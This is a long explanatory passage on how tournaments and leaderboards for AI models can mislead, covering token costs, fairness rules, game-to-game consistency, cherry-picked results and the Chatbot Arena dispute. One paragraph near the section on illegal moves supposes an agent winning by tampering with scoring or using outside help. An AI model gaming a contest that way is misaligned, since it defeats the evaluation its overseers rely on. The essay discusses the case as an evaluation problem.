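| Kimi K2.7 Code / OpenCode | 0 | 6 |

Luna used more tokens per match than Kimi on average (27.7 million against 21.1 million) but cost less ($0.92 against $4.96). Luna finished above only 30% of its opponents and Kimi above 25%, so neither was strong. They were on different frontiers mainly because Luna was cheap and Kimi wrote little.

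These frontiers are also uncertain, because each entrant played only 12 matches per game. When Zhang and colleagues resampled the matches, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness stayed on the dollar frontier in 90% of resamples for the game Brass, but in only 44% for Splendor.

Harnesses change spending too. Qwen3.8-Max finished above 70% of its opponents in the Qwen Code harness, at $47.99 per match, and above 58% in OpenCode, at $14.98. It used only 31% more tokens in Qwen Code, so most of the extra cost came from the kind of tokens it used. The formula for the cost of a match is

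C = p_in × (I − H) + p_cache × H + p_out × O,

where I is the number of input tokens, H is the number of those that the provider had already processed and stored, O is the number of output tokens, and each p is a price per token. Stored input is much cheaper. A harness that keeps resending the same text in a form the provider can reuse may therefore cost far less than one that rewrites it each time.

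Ranking models by rating points per cent spent would give an order that depends on where the rating scale starts. In the ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Terra gets 202 points per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol gets 116. If the scale's zero were 200 points higher, Terra would get 10 and Sol 33. Zhang and colleagues avoid such ratios for this reason.

Price changes can also alter a ranking without any new games. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a rating of 222 at a standardised cost of 2.50 cents, and is off the frontier because GPT-6.1 Sol is stronger at 2.40. A 5% price cut would put it on the frontier. Zhang and colleagues used prices from 28 August 2026, with DeepSeek's models at the busy-hour rate and one Qwen model at a promotional rate. Someone who runs DeepSeek's models outside busy hours might get a different frontier. If organisers publish the number of each kind of token alongside the cost,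 readers can redo the calculation at current prices.

### Four ways to make a match fair

An organiser who wants to compare two models on equal terms has to decide what to equalise.

| Rule | Question it answers | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | Which model plays best for a given price? | Models with low or discounted prices |
| Equal tokens | Which model does most with a given amount of text? | Large models, which compute more per token |
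| Equal clock time | Which model plays best before a deadline? | Models on fast hardware, and teams working in parallel |
| Each at its best setting | How well can each model play? | Models that keep improving as they spend more |

Giving each side the same amount of money to spend makes for a comparison that suits a buyer. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 1 cent per thousand tokens and GPT-6 Astra about 4.6 cents. With 10 cents per turn, Carbon could use about 10,000 tokens and Astra about 2,200. A developer could improve its model's results under this rule by selling the model at a loss.

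Giving both sides the same number of tokens takes prices out of the comparison, but it doesn't equalise computation, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can use more tokens in one model than in another. In the tic-tac-toe test, GPT-5 mini at medium effort chose optimal moves about as often as GPT-5 nano at high effort, but used a tenth as many tokens. An equal-token match would favour mini, even if nano's tokens were cheap enough to make it the better buy.

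Setting both models to "high" satisfies none of these rules. At that setting, nano used almost four times as many tokens per move as mini. Some models don't offer the choice, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts its thinking length automatically.

In human chess, both players normally get the same amount of time. Each player's clock runs only on their own turn, and a player who runs out of time usually loses. Players decide how to divide their time, so knowing which positions need long thought is part of the skill. The international chess federation, FIDE, keeps separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz games because a player can be much better at one speed than another.

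A time limit is less fair between models than between human players, because a company can run its model on faster hardware or put several agents to work at once. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives its chess program a fixed amount of search instead of a fixed number of seconds, so a faster computer lets it finish sooner but not play better. The program has separate ratings for play without search and at each of four search budgets. This works well for studying one program, but it doesn't provide a common unit for comparing different programs, because a step of search can take far more computation in one than in another.

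Letting each side use its best setting suits someone who wants to know what the models can do at all, for example to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Organisers have to find that setting by testing, since the example of Opus 5 suggests that the highest setting isn't always the best.

The choice of rule can decide the winner. In Arena's coding index, Claude Fable 5.2 comes first when cost and time don't matter, with a score of 1,487 at a median of $33.11 and an hour per task. Among models with a median cost under $2.50, Gemini 4 Carbon comes first with 1,291. Among those with a recorded median time under ten minutes, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort comes first with 1,315. The agents weren't working under these limits and might have scored differently if they had been.

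Separate ratings are probably the best idea to borrow from chess. An organiser could enter each model at a low, a medium and a high budget, fit ratings for all the entrants together, and plot rating against cost. Readers could then find the budget they care about and see whether one model is better throughout or only when it spends more. This is expensive because it triples the number of entrants, but the organiser could start with the leading models.

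### When speed is part of the game

In a turn-based game with a generous time limit, a model isn't penalized for being slow. Game Arena's poker allows 60 minutes for each action, so its results show almost nothing about speed.

In a real-time game, play continues while the model thinks, so more thinking can improve each decision and still make the model lose. At 100 tokens per second, GPT-5 mini's average tic-tac-toe move would take about 3.5 seconds at low effort and 19 seconds at high effort. A fighting game could be over by then. That is a good reason to use low effort, as the models in the Mortal Kombat II match did, though their unequal preparation is a separate problem.

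The game then sets the time limit, so organisers don't need to add one. But the result also depends on the speed of the provider's servers and connection. Running the same weights on faster hardware makes an entrant stronger, and heavy demand on the servers at some times of day can make it weaker. Organisers should record how long each reply took and spread the games over different times of day.

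Organizers can also pause the game while a model thinks, which largely removes speed from the contest and tests how well the model chooses moves. Someone choosing a model to control a robot needs the real-time result, while someone studying how well models plan may prefer the paused one. Running both versions would show whether a model lost because it chose badly or because it chose too late.

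## What ability does a win measure?

Even if two models have equal budgets and play enough games to rule out luck, the result only shows which one plays that game better through that harness. Researchers can test whether the win reflects general capability by changing the game, the harness or the format and checking whether the same model still wins.

### The case for games

People who run game tournaments argue that winning takes abilities we want in any agent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say chess requires planning and search, while poker requires estimating odds, managing risk and adapting to an opponent. They argue that these abilities apply directly to real decisions under uncertainty, such as those in financial strategy, supply chains and disaster response. Their third game, Werewolf, is played through conversation, so players must negotiate, form alliances, and tell or detect lies.

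ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar case for interactive tests. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to explore, learn how its surroundings behave, work out its goal with little feedback, and plan how to reach it.

Games can show how an agent copes with its own mistakes. A bad move leaves the agent in a worse position, which the opponent then tries to make worse still, whereas a wrong answer in an exam doesn't make the next question harder. Someone who wants an agent to run a long project needs to know how it handles such setbacks.

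A win is weak evidence of general ability. Stockfish plans chess moves better than any language model but can't do anything else. A language model has much broader skills, but its skill at chess could still fail to carry over to other tasks. It may have learned common patterns from the many chess games in its training data, or its developer may have deliberately trained it on chess. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, and compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

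### From one game to another

If winning reflects a general ability, models that do well at one game should tend to do well at others. In the 2026 tournaments that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at both chess and Werewolf but lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands at poker. Among the ten models that played both chess and poker, the better chess player was also the better poker player in 26 of 45 pairs (58%). Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half. Chess and Werewolf rankings agreed on 21 of 28 pairs (75%). The team concluded that strength is not consistent across games.

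These percentages are rough because they come from so few models. Plomecka and colleagues' larger tournament gives better estimates. The table covers the 28 models that played poker there, all of which also played the other three games. In Lines of Action, each player tries to gather all their pieces into one connected group.

| Games compared | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|
| Chess and poker | 62% |
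| Chess and Lines of Action | 68% |
| Poker and Lines of Action | 73% |
| Four in a Row and Lines of Action | 78% |

Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would usually agree on between 37% and 63% of pairs. Agreement between the chess and poker rankings falls within that range, so a chess ranking is a poor guide to poker. The other three figures are too high to be chance, which suggests that the games require some of the same abilities, although part of the agreement may just reflect newer models being better at most things.

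In the table, poker results predict the Lines of Action ranking at least as well as chess results do, even though chess and Lines of Action are both planning games with no hidden information. This doesn't fit the idea that some games test planning and others test reasoning about people.

Google's models may have a narrow strength in chess. All eight finished in the top 12 of 39 at chess, with an average rank of 6, compared with 14 at checkers and 18 at Lines of Action. A typical model would rank 20th. Google's training data may have included more chess, the company may have trained for it, or the chess harness may happen to suit its models. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, but the uneven results are a reason not to treat a chess win by a Google model as evidence about planning in general.

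### Ten games in one ranking

Using many games should make one narrow strength matter less. Plomecka and colleagues combine ten games in a single Bradley–Terry fit. An ordinary fit would give more influence to games with more results, and 29,932 of the 147,015 results came from poker, compared with 8,838 from chess. The researchers therefore weight each result by 1/N, where N is the number of results from that game. One chess result counts as much as 3.4 poker results, and each game contributes a tenth of the total weight.

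| Model | Combined rating | 95% interval | Best rank in a game | Worst rank in a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416 to 432 | 1st (six games) | 39th (Dots and Boxes) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354 to 368 | 2nd (Four in a Row, Word Association) | 11th (checkers) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349 to 364 | 1st (Dots and Boxes) | 15th (Coin Game) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306 to 321 | 1st (poker) | 18th (Dark Hex) |
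| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277 to 290 | 1st (Coin Game) | 16th (Four in a Row) |

Carbon's lead is much too large to be luck, while Argon's 5-point lead over Fable 5.2 could easily be luck. But none of the top three played poker, because the poker results stop in early October. That matters because chess and poker were the two games whose results agreed least in the earlier comparison, and Carbon is the best chess player in the pool.

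The order at the top hardly depends on how the researchers combine the games. Of the six alternative rules mentioned earlier, which included averaging win rates and pooling all results without weights, five kept the same four models in the top four places. The sixth, which gave equal weight to each category of game, put GPT-5.5 fourth and GPT-6 Astra fifth. No rule moved any model by more than five places. The same four models also stayed on top when the researchers left out any one of the ten games.

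So the ranking doesn't depend on one formula or one game, but it does depend on which ten games are in the suite. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game requires each of six abilities. Six of the ten games scored at least 4 for planning. Only Word Association, in which one player gives clues to help a teammate find the right words, scored above 1.2 for language. Weighting the games equally therefore gives planning much more influence than language.

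The researchers also use these ratings to draw a skill profile of each model. A model's planning score, for example, is an average of its results, weighted toward games that demand more planning. These profiles are a convenient summary, but they don't test the abilities separately. If a model won at chess by remembering patterns, its planning score would still rise. Some of the demand ratings also come from very few people, since only three of the 15 researchers knew Lines of Action or Coin Game well enough to rate them.

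A combined rating can also be a bad guide to a particular game. Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 68 points overall, which implies that Carbon would score about 60% against Fable 5.2. But their chess ratings imply 87%, and their Dots and Boxes ratings imply less than 1%, though a harness problem may explain Carbon's result in Dots and Boxes. Across the pool, two models differ by an average of 235 points in a single game but only 92 points on the combined scale, because a model's strengths in some games offset its weaknesses in others.

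### Comparing games with other tests

If games measure general ability, their rankings should also resemble those from other kinds of test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models lead the index.

The index doesn't cover exactly the same models as the game ranking, which Gemini 4 Carbon leads, so the apparent conflict between them may not be real. GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the game ranking, where its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is fourth. Fable 5.2 does well on both lists. The rankings disagree about Carbon only if the index includes it, which would need checking.

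A fairer comparison uses only models on both lists. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives earlier index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The game ranking puts them in the same order, with 313, 232 and 222 points. This is weak support, since two unrelated rankings would put three models in the same order one time in six.

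Lee also found that the leading model on ordinary benchmarks depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. So differing rankings across games are not by themselves a weakness specific to games.

Real work is a more demanding comparison. Hong and colleagues gave models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. In the game ranking, Astra is 82 points ahead of Fable 5.1, which implies that it would take about 62% of the points in games between them. The office work showed no sign of a similar advantage. This evidence covers only one pair of models and one employer's tasks, but claims about general capability need evidence of this kind. When Hong later tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2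 Astra, neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The same models in a different harness

Changing models' harnesses can change their ranking even when their weights stay the same. By November, eight of the 23 models in the first ranking by Plomecka and colleagues had the upgraded harness described earlier. Only 2 of the 105 pairs among the other 15 models changed order, compared with 34 of the 253 pairs among all 23. One model moved eight places. Claude Opus 4.8 trailed o3 by 55 points before its harness upgrade and led it by 14 afterwards.

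The StarCraft benchmark shows how hard such changes can be to interpret. McPheeters ranked Claude Opus 5.5 in a tie for first with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but in a three-way tie for third in October, behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were the same versions in both months, but much else had changed.

| | September (v0.1) | October (v0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | One neutral harness for every model | Each developer's own coding tool |
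| Reasoning effort | High | Maximum, except Gemini 4 Argon, whose highest setting is high |
| Models | Ten | Nine, some of them newer |
| Opponents in the final games | 61 bots, 49 of them written by models | 13 fixed bots: ten competitive ones by human programmers and three demonstration bots |
| Games against each opponent | 6 | 18 |
| Strongest practice opponents | Stardust | Stardust and PurpleWave |
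| Score | Expected win rate against 12 reference bots, calculated from Elo ratings and rescaled | Actual win rate against the 13 fixed bots |

The hour of working time, the programming language, the three maps and the five bots per model stayed the same.

Any of these changes might have hurt Opus 5.5 or helped GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's coding tool may suit its model better than Anthropic's does. Maximum effort may also be a disadvantage under a time limit, since a model that thinks longer has less of its hour left for practice games. A bot that beats other models' bots may do less well against human-written ones.

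Chance differences between bots are a less likely explanation for the October gap. The best and worst of GPT-6 Astra's five bots were 9 points apart, and Opus 5.5's were 8 points apart. These spreads suggest a standard error of about 1.6 points for each model's average, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 5 points. Gemini 4 Argon was less consistent, with 18 points between its best and worst bots. Its average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so its exact rank among the three tied models, which all scored between 37 and 39, means little.

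McPheeters could separate some of the causes without asking any model to write more code. Playing the September bots against the October opponents would show how much the new opponents and scoring mattered. To separate the effects of the harness and reasoning effort, each model would have to write new bots, some in the neutral harness at maximum effort and some in its developer's tool at high effort. Until someone does this, the October result is evidence about Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at maximum effort with an hour to work, which may be just what a customer wants to know, but it isn't evidence that the September result was wrong.

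### What the StarCraft score measures

In the records of the October runs, McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing those bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing to them. Three of the weaker models rarely or never played against those seven.

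If practice causes the higher scores, the benchmark partly measures whether a model looks for difficult tests of its own work, a habit that would be useful in many kinds of programming. But causation could also run the other way, because a model that writes a decent bot quickly has more time to practise and more reason to try strong opponents. The comparison also covers only nine models, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Requiring some runs to practise against strong bots and others against weak ones would show whether practising against strong bots raises scores.

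The October format also lets a model write code that exploits how particular opponents play, because all 13 bots in the final games were available for practice. In September, about 80% of a bot's opponents were written by other models or in another run of the same model, so the model couldn't have practised against them. Testing the October bots against a few hidden opponents would show whether they play StarCraft well or are mainly tuned to beat the 13 practice bots.

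Even with this preparation, the best models were far behind the best human programmers. GPT-6 Astra had a 7% win rate against three of the strongest human-written bots, which corresponds to a deficit of about 450 rating points. The models had only an hour each, so these results don't show what they could do with more time. However, McPheeters notes that real tournaments between human-written bots are harder, since the benchmark uses only three maps, each for two players.

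In September the benchmark correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks. In October it still correlated with two of them, a set of olympiad programming problems and a collection of unusual machine learning tasks, but no longer correlated strongly with Terminal-Bench. Its rank correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely reported general ranking, was only 0.26. McPheeters suggests that developers may now be tuning models for the best-known benchmarks, which would make those scores less informative.

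That may be right, but the StarCraft benchmark had changed its harness, effort settings, opponents and models. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance is an unlikely explanation. A sample that small could also easily show a correlation of 0.26 when the true one is well above that.

StarSkirmish could become a training target as well. The September page invites developers to ask about a reinforcement learning version, in which a model would practise the task and be rewarded for success. Using it would probably improve a model's StarCraft bots much more than its other code. Readers of later editions will need to know which models had trained on the game.

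### One round or five

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. LLM Skirmish (2026) had five models write programs to control units in a real-time strategy game based on Screeps. In each round, every model submitted a program and played each of the others once. It could then read the results and revise its program for the next round. Each of the five tournaments lasted five rounds.

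Claude Opus 4.5 won 85% of its matches and Gemini 3 Pro came last with 26%. To compare the programs themselves, the organisers then simulated matches between all 125 of them. Gemini's first-round programs won 70% of their simulated matches, the highest rate of any model, but its programs from later rounds won 15%, the lowest. The other four models' win rates rose by 6 to 20 percentage points from the first round to the last.

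In the simulation, programs from every round faced the same pool of opponents, so Gemini's fall wasn't simply due to its opponents getting better. Its later programs were worse than its first ones. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, even though there were only five first-round programs. If win rates for programs by the same model typically differed by 20 points, the difference between the averages for five early programs and 20 later ones would have a standard error of about 10 points, much smaller than the observed difference of 55 points.

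LLM Skirmish suggests that the cause was how Gemini used the earlier results. It loaded more of them into its context, the text a model can draw on at one time, than any other model did, and models often perform worse as their context fills up. The organisers also say the harness, OpenCode, may have been unusually unsuitable for Gemini. They could test the first explanation by giving every model a short summary of the earlier results, and the second by repeating the contest in another harness.

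A one-round contest would therefore have suggested that Gemini was the best of the five at this task, but the five-round contest suggested that it was the worst. The first result may be more useful to someone who wants a short program written once, while the second is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to keep improving its work from long records. It would be too simple to describe either result as a measure of "strategy" or "coding".

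### Illegal moves and broken rules

An agent can also lose without being outplayed. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often each model had to retry a chess move because the first attempt was illegal or badly formatted. The two Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. A common mistake was to leave the king in check.

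Mistakes like this are evidence of a real weakness, because a model that loses track of the board can't plan properly. A good move written incorrectly is instead evidence of a problem with following instructions, and a correct reply that the harness misreads isn't evidence of any weakness in the model. To reduce these formatting problems, the chess harness accepts minor variations in notation.

The penalty for repeated failures also varies between games. A model loses the whole game in chess, at most one hand in poker, and one turn in Werewolf. An unreliable model could therefore look much worse at chess than at Werewolf even if it understood both equally well.

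Organisers should report losses from illegal moves separately. Suppose A beats B 30–10, but 15 of B's losses came from illegal moves. A won 75% of all the games, but only 60% of those that ended normally. The 75% is the better estimate of what would happen in another match under the same rules. The 60% is a rough guide to how well the models choose moves when both can follow the rules, though it may overstate B's ability, because B could have been losing many of the other 15 games anyway. Giving both models a list of legal moves and replaying the match would be a better test of how well they choose moves.

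An agent can win by breaking the rules, for example by interfering with the scoring or using outside help. Such a win isn't evidence of skill at the game, but it may show that the agent is good at finding flaws in software and willing to use them. Anyone thinking of deploying the agent would want to know about both the ability and the willingness, so the organiser should leave the game out of the ranking and publish the incident separately.

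Vague rules make this harder. A shortcut that nobody prohibited may be a legitimate strategy, and banning it after one model has used it is unfair to that model. Organisers can reduce disputes by stating in advance what agents may access and enforcing those limits in the harness.

### Opponents that stay the same

None of these comparisons shows whether models are improving, because measuring progress requires an opponent that doesn't change. If every model in a pool became 200 points stronger, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would their ratings.

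For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use Stockfish at several reduced strengths, taking each setting's approximate rating from an established list of chess engines. Suppose a model scores 70% against a setting rated 1500 and 40% against one rated 1700. The first result implies a rating of about 1647 and the second about 1630, so the model's rating is probably near 1640. If next year's model scores 70% against the setting rated 1700, it is about 200 points stronger, regardless of how the rest of the pool has changed.

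The estimate places the model on a scale for chess engines, which differs from the scale for human players. A weakened engine may also make odd mistakes, and whether a language model exploits them tells us little about how it would play against people.

The October StarCraft benchmark goes further by having models play only fixed opponents instead of each other. This lets McPheeters add a new model without replaying old games and compare scores from different years more directly. The win rate against the top three bots is 7%, so scores also have plenty of room to rise.

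But a fixed set of opponents has the same drawbacks as a fixed set of questions. Developers can train against it, and once models win nearly every game, it no longer shows which is stronger. Organisers can delay these problems by adding stronger opponents over time, while keeping the old ones for comparison, and by holding a few back so that developers can't train against them.

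## Who chooses which results are seen?

Thousands of games against fixed opponents can still mislead if someone runs many contests and publishes only the best result. A confidence interval is reliable only if readers would have seen the result however it turned out.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model in a competition where ratings have a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest rating. The ratings differ only by chance, and the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The published rating is therefore about 15 points too high on average, even though each of the ten measurements was unbiased.

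| Versions tried | Average inflation if the standard error is 10 | Average inflation if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

Playing four times as many games with each version halves the standard error, and so halves the inflation. Playing new games with the chosen version and publishing only those results removes the inflation, because the luck that got the version chosen doesn't carry over to the new games.

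In practice the versions usually differ in quality, so the one with the highest rating also tends to be a better model. That part of the gain remains when the model plays new games. But a developer that tries 27 versions is more likely to find one that happens to suit the competition than a rival that enters only one.

### Matches that spread

The same thing can happen without anyone hiding results. Hobbyists stage many short matches between models, and a 6–0 score attracts more attention than a 6–5. If two models are equally good, there is about a 3% chance that one will beat the other 6–0. If 20 people each stage such a match, the chance of at least one 6–0 result is 47%, and with 50 people it is 80%. To judge the 6–0 result at Mortal Kombat II, readers would need to know how many similar matches ended closely and went unnoticed.

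A sweep that spread for this reason can still show which model is probably better, but it gives very little information about the size of the lead. If every match were made public, a 6–0 win would be about 11 times as likely for a model that wins 90% of its games as for one that wins 60%. If only sweeps are made public, the better model wins almost all of them in the first case and 92% in the second, so a published sweep barely helps to distinguish the two cases. If the person posting the results shares only their favourite model's sweeps, even the identity of the winner is uninformative.

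### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether large developers benefited from selection on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. They acknowledge that most of them worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 unnamed models on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The developers could see how these models scored and didn't have to publish the scores.

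The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was also different from the one Meta released. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the released version to the site.

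To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Even so, a developer who could publish only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred one version slightly.

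The researchers also simulated the effect of private testing. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Under the same assumptions, testing 20 variants should produce the larger gain. The first figure would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. The simulation therefore illustrates the effect but doesn't show how large it was on the real site.

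### Unequal sampling and quiet removals

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while no model from Reka, a small developer, took part in more than 3.3%. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%.

Extra votes narrow a model's confidence interval but don't by themselves raise its rating. The researchers were more worried that developers could train on visitors' requests. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. On a test of 500 questions taken from the site, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on the MMLU exam fell slightly, so the improvement was specific to the kind of question Arena's visitors ask.

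The site had also stopped, or nearly stopped, showing 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The proportions were similar for models with downloadable weights (about 88%) and proprietary ones (80%), but removals can still distort ratings when the mix of requests changes. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but was removed early would keep a rating based mainly on English.

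### The operators' reply

LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. That is plausible for luck alone. With 3,000 votes per variant and no ties, the standard error would be about 6 points and the inflation about 14, and ties would reduce both. The 11-point estimate excludes any gain from real differences between variants, which the operators regard as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model.

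LMArena also denied favouring large developers. It said anyone could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena put open models' share at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% obtained by adding the researchers' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models.

In an earlier reply, the operators said that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases, so that developers can't report just their highest score. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of variants, release the one that scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

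The site has since changed several of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes. Arena keeps a public list of retired models and, since July 2025, a log of changes to its methods. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and the score will appear. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an April version of the policy, also requires developers that launch a model on Arena shortly before its general release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

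Developers can still test many variants privately, and Arena says the number differs from one developer to another. Only the developer sees the results, and it can withdraw a variant before the test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for the publication of every score, but the policy includes neither. It also doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough. If the earlier votes stay in the calculation, adding an equal number of fresh ones would only halve the inflation.

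### Two votes out of 57,477

Someone can also select results after the votes are in, by deciding which to count. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, measured how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every subset would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The refitting confirms every reversal they report, though a smaller set of votes might sometimes have been enough.

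Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, the model that moved up had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Losses like these have the most influence because surprising results change a rating more.

Even so, removing two votes can reverse only a tiny lead. If a model has 4,000 votes, mostly from fairly even pairings, removing one very surprising loss raises its rating by about 0.2 points.

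This fragility differs from sampling error. The bootstrap resamples votes at random, while Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging ones to remove. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in all 100 on every other set of results they tested.

A statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the results. In a million games without draws, a lead of 2,000 wins is two standard errors, and removing 2,000 of the leader's wins, or 0.2% of the games, would erase it. In 100 games, a lead of two standard errors is 20 wins, so erasing it would mean removing 20% of the games. A large set of results can therefore look more fragile in percentage terms just because it is large enough to establish a small lead.

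| Results | Number removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so each pair had more votes. Its leader may also have been further ahead.

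The basketball result shows that rankings can be this fragile even when games have an objective winner. Game-based rankings of models are also fragile where two entrants are close. In the chess ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is 0.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, so removing one game could swap them. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in the combined ranking is much safer, since by a rough calculation, reversing it would mean removing hundreds of the model's 3,739 games.

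Surprising results may be correct, and none of this is a reason to delete them. When models are closely matched, anyone who can exclude a few results after seeing the scores may be able to choose the leader.

### When the organiser has an entrant

Control over which results are seen is a particular concern when an organiser's own models are competing. Google runs Game Arena, and two Google models lead its combined ranking. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* was written entirely by people who worked for Google DeepMind or Kaggle.

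The published results show no sign of manipulation, and some are awkward for Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the earlier ranking, and Gemini 4 Carbon is last at Dots and Boxes in the current one. The organisers retired six models in early October, two each from Google and OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and xAI. They name all six and keep their results in the ratings.

A more realistic worry is that reasonable decisions could favour Google without anyone intending it. Its staff choose the games, write the instructions and decide when a harness needs an upgrade. Its model developers might also learn about new games before their rivals do. Combining the games in other ways can't rule out this bias, because every combination uses the same ten games and harnesses.

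Outsiders can check a good deal of this. The code for Game Arena's harness is public, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues record every chess move and poker hand and the models' reasoning. With these, outsiders can read the instructions each model received, look for moves the harness misread, and recalculate the ratings with different exclusions. For example, Plomecka and colleagues left 148 of the earlier Word Association games out of the current ranking because those games involved Claude Opus 5, which is no longer active in Word Association. Someone with the earlier records could put them back and see whether the ranking changes.

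Readers can't tell from the records whether a developer practised privately on the same games, or whether another harness would have changed the order. Testing the effect of another harness requires new games, but not necessarily many. At the published costs per turn, 30 chess games between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra would cost about $600. Carbon leads by 211 points in chess, so 30 games would have roughly an 80% chance of confirming that it is stronger.

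### Deciding the rules before the first game

Organisers can prevent much of this selection by publishing their plan before they start, which researchers call pre-registration. The plan should state:

- the exact model versions, reasoning effort and harness
- the number of games, or the rule for stopping
- which failures count as losses, and what would justify discarding a game
- how the results will become a ranking

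Organisers who use an adaptive scheduler can't promise a fixed number of games, but they can publish the scheduling rule in advance. Plomecka and colleagues tie each release to particular model versions, prompts and game definitions, and to random seeds where available. Without those details, someone who repeats a contest and gets a different result can't tell whether luck or a change in the model caused it.

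Organisers should publish every game, including abandoned and restarted ones. If they can't publish private tests, they can say how many there were. Suppose a rating has a standard error of 10 points and was the best of ten similar variants. A reader who knows this can subtract about 15 points to correct for this selection.

A hobbyist making a video can easily post the rules and the number of games beforehand and promise to report the score whatever it is. In the Mortal Kombat match, a plan like that could have specified whether a dispute about the rules justified a restart.

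The best check is for someone with no model in the contest to repeat the contest. Repeating it with the original harness would show whether luck or poor record-keeping explained the result. Writing a new harness from the published rules takes more work but would also test whether the result depended on the organiser's choices.
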